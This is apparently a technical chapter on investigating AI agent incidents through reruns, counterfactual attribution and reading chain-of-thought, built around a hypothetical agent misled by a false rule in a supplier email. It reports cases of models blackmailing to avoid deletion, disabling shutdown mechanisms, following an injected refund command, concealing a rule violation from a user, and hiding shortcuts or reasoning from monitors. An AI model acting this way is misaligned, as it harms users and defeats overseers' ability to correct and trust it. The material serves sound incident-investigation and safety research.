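Since the company can't recreate the original draws, it has to estimate how often the model writes the harmful filter when given the same input. It sends the recorded request that led to the script to the model 200 times and collects the resulting scripts. The longest request of the night was about 120,000 tokens, so this uses at most about 24 million input tokens.

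Before rerunning an incident, the investigator has to decide what counts as the same behavior. Khatchadourian's 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial cases show how much depends on this choice. In one set of 50 data problems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. It decided to quarantine one record with a negative price in all three runs, but called a tool for alerting a human in only one. In a few cases, another model called the same tools but reached different decisions across runs.

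The filter caused the harm on night 41, so the investigator counts the scripts that contain it, however the code is written. The investigator runs each of the 200 scripts on a fresh copy of the database and notes which ones delete invoices for being "pending". The harmful filter appears in 58 of them (29%).

A rate like this explains why a few attempts can mislead. If a behavior has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of avoiding it *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

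1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Attempts | Rate of 29% | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 64% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 87% | 18% |

If 29% of tries produce a harmful script, three tries will produce only harmless ones 36% of the time. An engineer who sees that result might conclude that night 41 was a freak event.

The same arithmetic affects tests of consistency. Khatchadourian gives the example of a model that picks one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs of this model all agree with probability 73%, but eight runs all agree with probability 43%. Anyone who compares the consistency of two agents should therefore run both the same number of times.

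If the behavior never appears, the investigator can still say how common it might be. The largest rate that would produce an empty result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is close to

*p* = 3/*n*

If none of 200 attempts produces the filter, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the agent writes it in fewer than 3/200, or 1.5%, of runs. At a rate of 1.5%, an agent that runs every night would still write the filter five or six times a year.

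### How certain the 29% is

Another 200 regenerations would probably not give exactly 58 harmful scripts again. A confidence interval gives a range for the true rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for counts of this kind. If *p̂* is the observed share, *n* the number of attempts, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

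With *p̂* = 0.29 and *n* = 200, the numerator is 0.2996 ± 0.0636 and the denominator is 1.0192, so the interval runs from 23% to 36%.

The textbook formula, *p̂* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives nearly the same answer here. It fails when a behavior appears every time or never, because the square root is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which implies complete certainty. Seyedkazemi Ardebili uses the Wilson interval for this reason. NovaFabric recorded all 130 model calls in its test, so the Wilson interval for the true rate is 97% to 100%, while the textbook formula would give exactly 100%.

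Neither formula suits a test of something that should hold by design. Ordinary software with fixed answers has no random element to sample, so trying different kinds of run is more useful than repeating the same one. For this reason, Chronicle's 20 identical replays should not be read as allowing a failure rate of up to 15%, the figure the 3/*n* rule gives.

The interval assumes that the 200 attempts are independent and that conditions stay the same throughout. If the provider replaces the model after the first hundred, the 29% averages two models' rates and may not match either. The investigator should check the recorded model names and compare the first hundred results with the second hundred.

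The 29% also applies only to the input from night 41. On the forty earlier nights, with other emails and invoices, the filter appeared once. To learn the rate for an ordinary night, the company would have to regenerate from the inputs of many nights, not just repeat the same few more often. Seyedkazemi Ardebili ran into this problem with ten scenarios, each recorded ten times. All ten recordings of a scenario got the same completeness score, so the 100 runs provided only ten independent results. The correct margin of error was 6.4 percentage points, whereas treating all 100 runs as independent would have given 1.7.

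The 29% also doesn't cover the whole run, because the investigator regenerated only one reply and kept everything before it fixed. If the agent started again at 2:00, it might look at different sample invoices before writing its script, and the rate could be higher or lower. Regenerating whole runs takes more compute and gives results that are harder to interpret, but it comes closer to what will happen on the next night.

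### Why a failed reproduction does not clear the model

Suppose the company complains to the model's provider, whose engineers run the task 50 times, see no harmful filter and reply that they can't reproduce the fault. Their result is compatible with any fault rate up to 6%. More importantly, if the harness's record is sound, the model wrote the filter on night 41, even if every later run produces a harmless script.

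A reproduction may also fail because the engineers tested under different conditions. They may have used a newer version of the model, set the temperature to zero, or entered the instruction without the twelve emails and the sample invoices. If the true rate under the original conditions is anywhere near 29%, the probability of 50 harmless scripts in a row is less than one in ten million. Chance can't explain that gap, so the conditions must have been different. The company and the provider should then compare the requests they sent byte by byte, because a difference between them may be producing the filter.

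The 58 harmful scripts show that the model readily writes this filter when it gets the input from night 41, so the incident was not a freak event. But they don't show which part of the input is responsible, because all 200 requests contained the supplier's email, the sample invoices and the company's vague instruction. To find out, the investigator has to change one of these at a time and measure the rate of harmful scripts again.

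## Tracing the cause to an instruction, a document or a step

The investigator uses counterfactual reruns, which means regenerating the code with one thing changed, to find out which part of night 41's input produced the bad filter. In practice, part of the input counts as a cause of the harm if changing it changes how often the harm occurs.

effect = *P*(harm, with the input as recorded) − *P*(harm, with one part changed)

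"Harm" here means a script that deletes invoices because they are "pending". Both rates come from interventions, in which the investigator sets the input on purpose instead of comparing nights on which it happened to differ. The company's history can't settle the question because only one run had the supplier's email, and that run also had its own sample invoices and eleven other messages.

The investigator deletes only the supplier's sentence about "pending" invoices from the recorded request and collects 200 new scripts. Two of them (1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 3.6%) contain the filter, compared with 29% when the sentence is present. The sentence therefore raises the rate by 28 percentage points, or between 22 and 35 allowing for sampling error.

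The 1% rate also makes night 17 less puzzling. If the model wrote the filter 1% of the time without a false rule in its input, the chance of seeing it at least once in forty nights would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. This is a rough estimate because the other nights had different inputs.

### Whether the sentence was necessary

The 28 points are the sentence's average effect, but the company wants to know whether the filter that appeared on one particular night would have appeared without the sentence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the relevant quantity the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred.

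If the model runs twice on each of 1,000 sets of random draws, once with the sentence in its input and once without, it writes the filter for about 290 sets with the sentence and about 10 without it. Even if all 10 are among the 290, the model writes the filter for the other 280 only when the sentence is there, so the sentence was necessary in at least 280 of the 290 cases.

In symbols, let *A* mean that a set of draws gives the filter with the sentence, and *B* that the same set gives it without. *P*(*A* and *B*) can't be larger than *P*(*B*), so

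*P*(*A* and not *B*) = *P*(*A*) − *P*(*A* and *B*) ≥ *P*(*A*) − *P*(*B*)

Dividing by *P*(*A*) gives the probability of necessity:

*P*(not *B* | *A*) ≥ (*P*(*A*) − *P*(*B*)) / *P*(*A*) = (0.29 − 0.01) / 0.29 = 0.97

The 97% is a minimum because the sentence might occasionally steer the model away from the filter. If it never does, the probability is exactly 97%. Using the least favorable ends of both confidence intervals, 23% and 3.6%, lowers the minimum to roughly 85%.

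The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The recorded request is complete, and the model and its servers behave as they did on night 41.
- Deleting the sentence changes nothing else that matters.
- Night 41 was an ordinary draw, so the investigator knows nothing about its random choices except that they led to the filter.
- The model's earlier replies, which are also part of the request, don't repeat the sentence.

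The last assumption is easy to miss. Suppose the supplier's sentence had led the model to write a plan at 2:04 to "treat pending invoices as duplicates". If the investigator deleted only the sentence, the plan would remain in the input, the model would probably still write the filter, and the email would look harmless. The investigator should therefore search the model's earlier replies for anything that repeats or builds on the sentence. If there is any, the rerun has to start from when the email arrived, so that the model writes its plan again without the sentence.

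### The vague instruction as a second cause

When one cause has a probability of 97%, other causes can still have probabilities above 3%. The company's instruction never defined "duplicate", so the investigator writes a version that defines it as an invoice with the same supplier and number as an older one. The investigator then tests both versions of the instruction with and without the supplier's sentence, which gives four rates.

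| | Original instruction | Instruction that defines "duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
| With the supplier's sentence | 58 of 200 (29%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Without it | 2 of 200 (1%) | 0 of 200 |

By the same formula, the probability that the vagueness was necessary is at least (0.29 − 0.02) / 0.29, or 93%. The two figures add up to far more than 100% because the harm usually needed both causes. Removing either would probably have saved the invoices.

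If the company wants shares that add up to the total, it can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. The rate is zero when the instruction is clear and the supplier's sentence is absent. Adding the sentence first raises the rate by 2 points, and adding it after the vagueness raises it by 28, so its average contribution is 15 points. The vagueness adds 1 point if it comes first and 27 if it comes second, so its average is 14 points, which brings the total to the full 29.

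These shares describe how the model reacts and are a poor measure of blame. They also depend on which causes the investigator chose to include. Adding "nobody checked the script before it ran" to the list would shrink the other two shares. For preventing a repeat, it matters more that the company can rewrite its own instruction but can't control what suppliers send.

Researchers have found large effects from innocent-looking instructions before. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, describes a test by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and could blackmail somebody to prevent it. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, which is still high. The formula gives a probability of necessity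 of at least 79% for the instruction.

In another case from the essay, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the researchers said which instruction had priority, the behavior disappeared.

### Finding the part to test

The supplier's sentence was easy to suspect because it contained the word "pending". When no part of the input stands out, the investigator needs input attribution, which scores each part by how much it influenced the output.

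The most direct way to find the cause is to remove each of the twelve messages in turn and measure the rate again. With 200 regenerations per message, each using up to 120,000 input tokens, this takes up to 288 million input tokens. A binary search uses fewer. It removes six messages at once, checks whether the rate falls, and keeps halving the group that contains the cause. If a single message is responsible, this finds it in about four rounds.

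Some methods avoid generating new scripts altogether. They take the script that the model actually wrote and calculate how probable it was with and without each part of the input:

score = log *P*(recorded script | whole input) − log *P*(recorded script | input without the part)

This needs one pass through the model for each version of the input instead of 200 new scripts. In the three-token example at the start, the supplier's email raised the probability of `status` from 0.090 to 0.422. The email's score for that token is the natural logarithm of the ratio between them, 4.7, which is about 1.5.

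Such scores apply only to one exact text. Deleting a message might make the recorded wording much less likely even though the model would still write the same filter in other words. The method also requires the model's probabilities for text that the customer supplies, which many hosted services don't return. It is best used to draw up a shortlist of possible causes, which the investigator can then test with reruns.

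Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated the whole search in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). Their software, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a model picks out an unexpected behavior. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming them should prevent the error, which the software can test.

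The researchers also tested whether an investigator could skip the reruns by examining the target model's internal activity. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a behavior, using one of three tools that read that activity. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the suspicious feature and the behavior, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

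Most of the behaviors in the study were simple, so such tools might be more useful on complicated ones. For now, their output can justify running an experiment but can't replace it. CHIVE's 30 samples per edit are enough to detect an effect as large as that of the supplier's sentence, but too few to reliably tell a rate of 1% from one of 5%.

### The step that did the damage and the step that decided on it

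Investigators often have to say which step in an agent's run went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows why it is usually a mistake to blame the step that did the damage. For example, a customer hides a command in a message to a support agent, telling it to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. The call that issued the refund only carried out the decision made in the previous step.

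The false rule entered the run with the supplier's email. The model then chose the filter when it wrote the script, and the database deleted the invoices on night 41. Cai and colleagues use the term "compromise entry point" for the point where malicious content enters. Once it is found, the user knows which document to remove and the developers know where to add logging.

Each of these steps suggests a different repair. The company could limit deletions at the database, have someone review scripts before they run, or keep suppliers' emails out of the agent's input. The question "Which step caused it?" has no single answer until the investigator specifies what kind of cause they mean.

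### How well models find the step by reading

Asking another model to read the transcript and name the faulty step takes far less work than rerunning anything. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test of this, a benchmark named Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems answering questions that often require web research. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have 5 to 130 steps.

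The benchmark defines a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have made the failed run succeed. If a log has several, the earliest counts. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the decisive error in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the logs all at once, one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, and by repeatedly splitting the log and choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time.

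The well-known 14% is the average of four results for the step-by-step method, which range from 7% to 26%. The method was tested on both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer to the original question. On the short logs without the answer, no method beat random guessing, which would be right 19% of the time. On the longest logs, all three methods scored close to zero.

Newer models do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the highest score on the short logs, 55.2%, using Claude Opus 5. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the highest on the long logs, 39.3%, using Claude Opus 4.8 with an ordinary prompt, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Their percentages would fit a test that used only 28 of the 58 long logs. If so, Opus 4.8 got 11 right, and its true rate could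 be anywhere from 24% to 58%. Opus 5, reading step by step, scored 36% on the long logs in one study and 26% in the other, so small differences between methods mean little.

Some correct answers overstate how well a model can diagnose a failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of the long logs but the right step in only 7%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a simple program that looks for error messages, retries, repeated text and drift away from the task. On the long logs, the program found the right step 17.2% of the time, the same rate as a GPT-4o judge. On the short logs, the judge did better, at 30% against the program's 13%.

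The answer key may partly explain the low scores, because a model that disagrees with it isn't always wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has more than one reasonable explanation and collects expert labels from several perspectives. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some logs in the successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, have several acceptable answers.

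Zheng and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the answer is present in a model's internal activity but missing from its output. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they processed the logs. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. But only the classifier had learned from logs with the answers marked, so some of the gain may come from learning where mistakes tend to occur in this benchmark.

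Night 41's run had 30 model calls, about the average length of the long logs, so a model given the transcript would probably pick the wrong step. Its answer would still be a sensible place to start the reruns, because even GPT-4o came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time on the long logs.

### Causal Agent Replay

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's open-source program from June 2026, treats a run, from the AI model's first input to the final outcome, as a structural causal model, which describes how each part of a system determines the next. To test a step, the program makes one of five kinds of change to it and lets the agent carry on from there many times.

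| Operation | What it does | Example from night 41 |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | Has the same model decide again from the same input | Collect new scripts from the recorded request |
| `do_action` | Forces a particular action | Run a script that matches supplier and number |
| `do_observation` | Replaces a tool's result | Return the supplier's email without the sentence |
| `do_context` | Edits the earlier history | Define "duplicate" in the instruction |
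| `do_policy` | Uses a different model from that step on | Have another model write the script |

Resampling is the basis for finding the step that caused a failure. The program keeps all earlier steps as they were, redraws one decision repeatedly and counts how many of the new runs end badly. If the original run ended badly and most of the new ones don't, that decision affected the outcome.

When the program resamples an early step, the agent also makes every later decision again, so the early step can seem important just because a later one came out differently. Suppose the investigator resamples three of the model's replies on night 41, 200 times each.

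| Reply resampled | Runs that still end badly | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which sample invoices to read | 52 (26%) | 74 points |
| Writing the script | 58 (29%) | 71 points |
| Writing the closing message | 200 (100%) | 0 |

The choice of sample invoices has the largest effect, but only because the model writes a new script in each of those runs. Shah's point-of-commitment rule addresses this by picking the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last step at which deciding again could still have saved the run. On night 41, it is the reply in which the model wrote the script.

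The rule works well here but can select a step that comes after the error. Suppose the agent had saved the script in one reply and run it in the next. When the investigator resamples the second reply, the model rereads the file and corrects the filter in 4 of 200 runs. That effect is small but statistically clear, so the rule selects the command that ran the file, even though the faulty filter was already in it. With only 20 reruns, the investigator would probably have seen no corrections and selected the earlier reply. Because the result depends partly on the number of reruns, a report should give the effects of all the steps, not just the selected one.

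The rule also favors later steps, whereas Who&When picks the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two methods can therefore select different steps in the same run and both be correct.

Resampling one step at a time can't handle steps that cause harm only together, so the program can also calculate Shapley values for steps. Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong with a probability of 0.3 when the program redraws it. The run always fails if both steps keep their original bad outcomes, fails with a probability of 0.3 if only one does, and fails with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if neither does. Keeping a step therefore adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 to the probability of failure if it is the first one kept, and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if it is the second. Each step's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.455.

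In an artificial run with three steps, the program estimated effects of 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and about zero for the third, which had no influence. The estimates totaled 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. Resampling the steps separately would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to nearly twice the correct total. In another artificial run with three steps, the program correctly identified the middle one as decisive.

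These tests show that the calculations are right when the causes are known and simple, but they don't measure how well the method works on real agents, where the steps are longer and the tools less predictable. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and the paper doesn't report a score on Who&When.

### AgenTracer's shortcut

AgenTracer trains a model to find the decisive step in a failed run by reading the log, without rerunning the agent. To label the training data, it replaces an action in a failed run with a correct one and checks whether the rerun succeeds. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the model is a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B, trained on 2,500 labeled failures, and it gives its reasoning along with the step it identifies.

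Once trained, AgenTracer can check thousands of logs for much less than it would cost to rerun them. But its answer for any one run is still a prediction, because nobody has rerun that case. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* also questions how reliable its automatic labels are, because the logs can be complex.

Replacing an action with a correct one tests whether the action affected the outcome, while resampling estimates how likely the model was to choose a better action. For night 41, a correct script would have left the pending invoices alone, so the replacement shows that the script mattered. Resampling puts the chance of the model writing a better script at 71%. If that figure were 1%, rerunning the agent would not be a practical remedy, and the company would have to change the input or the model.

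Newer trained methods have scored higher on some benchmarks than on others. *ReCast* (2026) ranks the correct step first in 84% of the logs in AFTraj-2K, but in only 36% and 27% of the logs in the two parts of TraceElephant. A published score may therefore not carry over to a company's own agent.

### Where counterfactual reruns can mislead

Deleting a sentence can change more than its meaning. The supplier's email may look odd with a gap in it, or the next sentence may refer to the missing one. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a clean change, which isolates just the suspected cause, is often hard to design. The investigator can guard against this by trying several edits:

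- Delete an unrelated sentence of the same length. The rate should stay near 29%.
- Replace the false sentence with a neutral one, such as a remark about office hours. The rate should fall to about 1%.
- Change "pending" to "void" in the sentence. If the model now writes scripts that delete "void" invoices, it is taking its rule from the email.

The third test is the most convincing because it involves predicting a specific new behavior. Replacing the sentence with a true one, which says that pending invoices are awaiting payment, tests a possible remedy rather than the effect of the original sentence, since it gives the model information it didn't have on night 41.

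Reruns that continue past a single reply also need working tools, because the agent may make calls that have no recorded answer. Shah excludes real tools with side effects from the method. The invoice company can use copies of its database, but it can't restore an outside website to its state on night 41. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a language model could simulate such services. The measured rate would then depend on the simulation as well as the agent, so the investigator should first check that the unchanged input still gives about 29%.

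Deleting one sentence at a time can miss the cause when several causes are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose that two suppliers had sent the same false rule. Deleting either sentence would leave the rate near 29%, because the other would remain, and the investigator might wrongly clear both. Halving the list of messages could fail for the same reason if one of the two ended up in each half. Deleting both sentences would bring the rate down to 1%. A good first test is therefore to remove all the suppliers' messages. If that lowers the rate and no single deletion does, the investigator should test combinations. Twelve messages have 4,096 possible combinations, which is too many to test, so Shah's program estimates Shapley values from a random selection of message orderings.

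Cost is the main limit on resampling long runs. Resampling each of the invoice agent's 30 replies 200 times, and continuing the run to the end each time, would take 93,000 model calls. If the input grows steadily to 120,000 tokens, that comes to about 7.6 billion input tokens, over 300 times as many as regenerating the script alone. A run twice as long would need about eight times as many input tokens, because it has twice as many steps to test, twice as many calls after each one on average, and inputs that are twice as long on average.

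The investigator can avoid most of this by resampling the middle step first. If some of the new runs end well, the point of commitment is probably later, and if they all end badly, it is probably earlier. Repeating this on the remaining half each time narrows 30 steps to one in five rounds. The search could pick the wrong step if an early choice leaves the agent little chance of success whatever it does next, so the investigator should also resample a few steps on either side of the answer.

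### METR's proposal for studying a model's tendencies

Each of these experiments explains only one run. On July 28, 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for using incidents to learn how a model tends to behave more generally. METR asks AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them. METR had documented 44 such incidents in its own report from May.

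The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first covers what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. The second covers whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which investigators can only find out with counterfactual reruns.

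The other group covers where the behavior came from. Investigators would look for training runs that rewarded it and ask whether the developer's planned remedy deals with the cause. They would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests ablation, or removing part of the training data, training again and seeing whether the behavior changes. This is the same idea as deleting the supplier's sentence, but each rerun requires training a model, so ablation will probably be practical only on a small scale.

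METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Greenblatt and two METR researchers published a much narrower inquiry in August, and they couldn't run counterfactual tests on the main model because they didn't have access to it. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate break-ins by Anthropic's models for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend.

The invoice company can run a small test of its agent's tendencies by putting false rules into emails about customer records or payment dates and measuring how often the model follows them. It could then vary the sender and how much damage following the rule would cause. If the model deletes data on a stranger's instructions in many of these tests, rewording the invoice instruction won't be enough, and the company should keep outsiders' messages away from any agent with permission to delete data.

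## What the agent's own reasoning and explanations are worth

Rerunning night 41 takes hundreds of model calls, but reading what the agent wrote about its own script takes a minute. The investigator may have three kinds of text to read:

- reasoning that the model writes before it acts, often called its chain of thought
- comments in the generated code, which Python ignores when it runs the script
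- explanations that the model gives when somebody questions it afterward

### How a model produces each kind of text

The model generates all three in the same way as the rest of its output, but they differ in what they can have influenced.

The model writes its reasoning before the script, so the reasoning can affect what the script does. If the model writes that "pending" invoices are duplicates, it becomes more likely to write a script that filters them out. But the model may have settled on its answer before it finishes reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of internal activity in which models settled on an answer early and kept writing reasoning.

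A comment can affect only the code that comes after it. Models learn to write comments from code that people commented for other programmers, so their comments tend to contain what a programmer would expect to read.

An explanation given afterward can't have influenced the script. Suppose an accountant asks the agent at 9:00 why it deleted the pending invoices. The harness sends the model the transcript with the question at the end, and the model generates a likely answer. The model has no stored memory of its computation at 2:09. It works from the same transcript as the investigator, or from the question alone if the harness has started a new conversation. Processing the same text again produces similar internal numbers, so the answer may contain some information about the original choice, but the random draws that led to the filter are gone.

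A simple check is to give the transcript to a different model and ask it the same question. If that model gives the same explanation, anyone could have worked it out from the transcript.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers test written reasoning by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models (anyone can download their weights). Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. The five kinds that added text to the question were influential 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role.

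It did in 69.7% of the cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not do consistently better. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint.

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
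| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The supplier's email is most like the professor's opinion, because in both cases the model adopts an outsider's claim. Nearly half the time, the models did not acknowledge the professor in their reasoning.

These rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. A second method searched for keywords, sent only unclear cases to three other models, and put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Similarly, an agent that mentions the supplier's email in its reasoning hasn't necessarily relied on it.

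Another problem with such experiments, raised in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), is that the model might have given the same answer without the hint. Young's comparison with an unhinted run reduces this problem, but a single run per question can't rule out chance.

### When the reasoning doesn't mention the email

Suppose that before doing any reruns, the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier's email influenced the script, and then finds no mention of it in the reasoning. If the reasoning would acknowledge a real influence 69.7% of the time, and would wrongly credit the email 5% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

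*P*(influence | no mention) = (0.5 × 0.303) / (0.5 × 0.303 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.24

If the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the email, the chance that the email influenced the agent falls from 50% to 24%, which is still too high to rule it out. The chance would fall to 10% with the best model's rate of mentioning real influences, and only to 39% with the worst model's. If the reasoning does credit the email, the same assumptions raise the chance to 93%. The 5% rate of crediting false influences is a guess, and rates from multiple-choice questions may not apply to an agent writing scripts. But a mention is stronger evidence of influence than an omission is evidence against it, as long as models omit real influences more often than they invent false ones.

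Models leave out more of what influenced them when they write for a reader than when they reason. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in an answer. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the question asked for an answer, not its source. Code comments are also written for a reader, so they probably leave out influences more often than reasoning does.

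### How the results have changed with newer models

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young's higher overall rate of 69.7% may not mean that models have improved, because Young also measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference in DeepSeek-R1's results to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model.

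Comparisons within Young's study are fairer. The newer DeepSeek model scored 89.9% against DeepSeek-R1's 74.8%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% against 56.3% for the older QwQ-32B. These two pairs suggest some improvement up to early 2026.

Evidence from later in 2026 is less encouraging, because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Deciding what counts as a duplicate invoice is much easier, so such a model could do it without writing down any of its reasoning.

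Safety researchers had already noticed that Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The institute's paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

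Models may also be getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at this. That is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to keep something out of it. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. It found that a model's control over its reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, and with training on text that other models wrote.

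The trend has exceptions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet. A new design also doesn't have to make reasoning less informative. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that drafts and revises whole blocks of text, and found its reasoning shorter than that of its ordinary counterpart, Gemma, but about as easy to monitor.

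Developers might be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It helped in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful. But reasoning can predict what a script will do without revealing what caused the agent to write it. For example, "I will delete the pending invoices" describes the script's action without mentioning the email.

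### The penalty Google applied by accident

Training can also unintentionally remove information from reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, October 2026) describes one such training run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meant for the model's work, was accidentally applied to its written reasoning too.

Cheng quotes figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

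If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. The model was therefore still mentioning most of its shortcuts, but apparently in fewer words. Anyone tracking only the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

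In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. But customers can't see how a provider trained its model, so an investigator who finds no suspicious wording can't rule out that training removed it.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) argues that even when nobody grades an agent's reasoning, rewarding results can favor motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that justifies whatever earns the reward. The paper is a theoretical analysis of incentives, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

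### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Despite these problems, a model's intentions are often plain in its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that this method misses some cases and may stop working as models change. Because reasoning can reveal intent, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack studied the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

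In an example from *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, an agent in an official Google tutorial received an unexpected response from a tool, and one of the agent's rules applied. The agent recognized this in its reasoning and noted that it could comply by refusing. It then broke the rule and concealed this from the user in its reply, after reasoning about how to do so. An investigator who had only the reply would have missed the violation.

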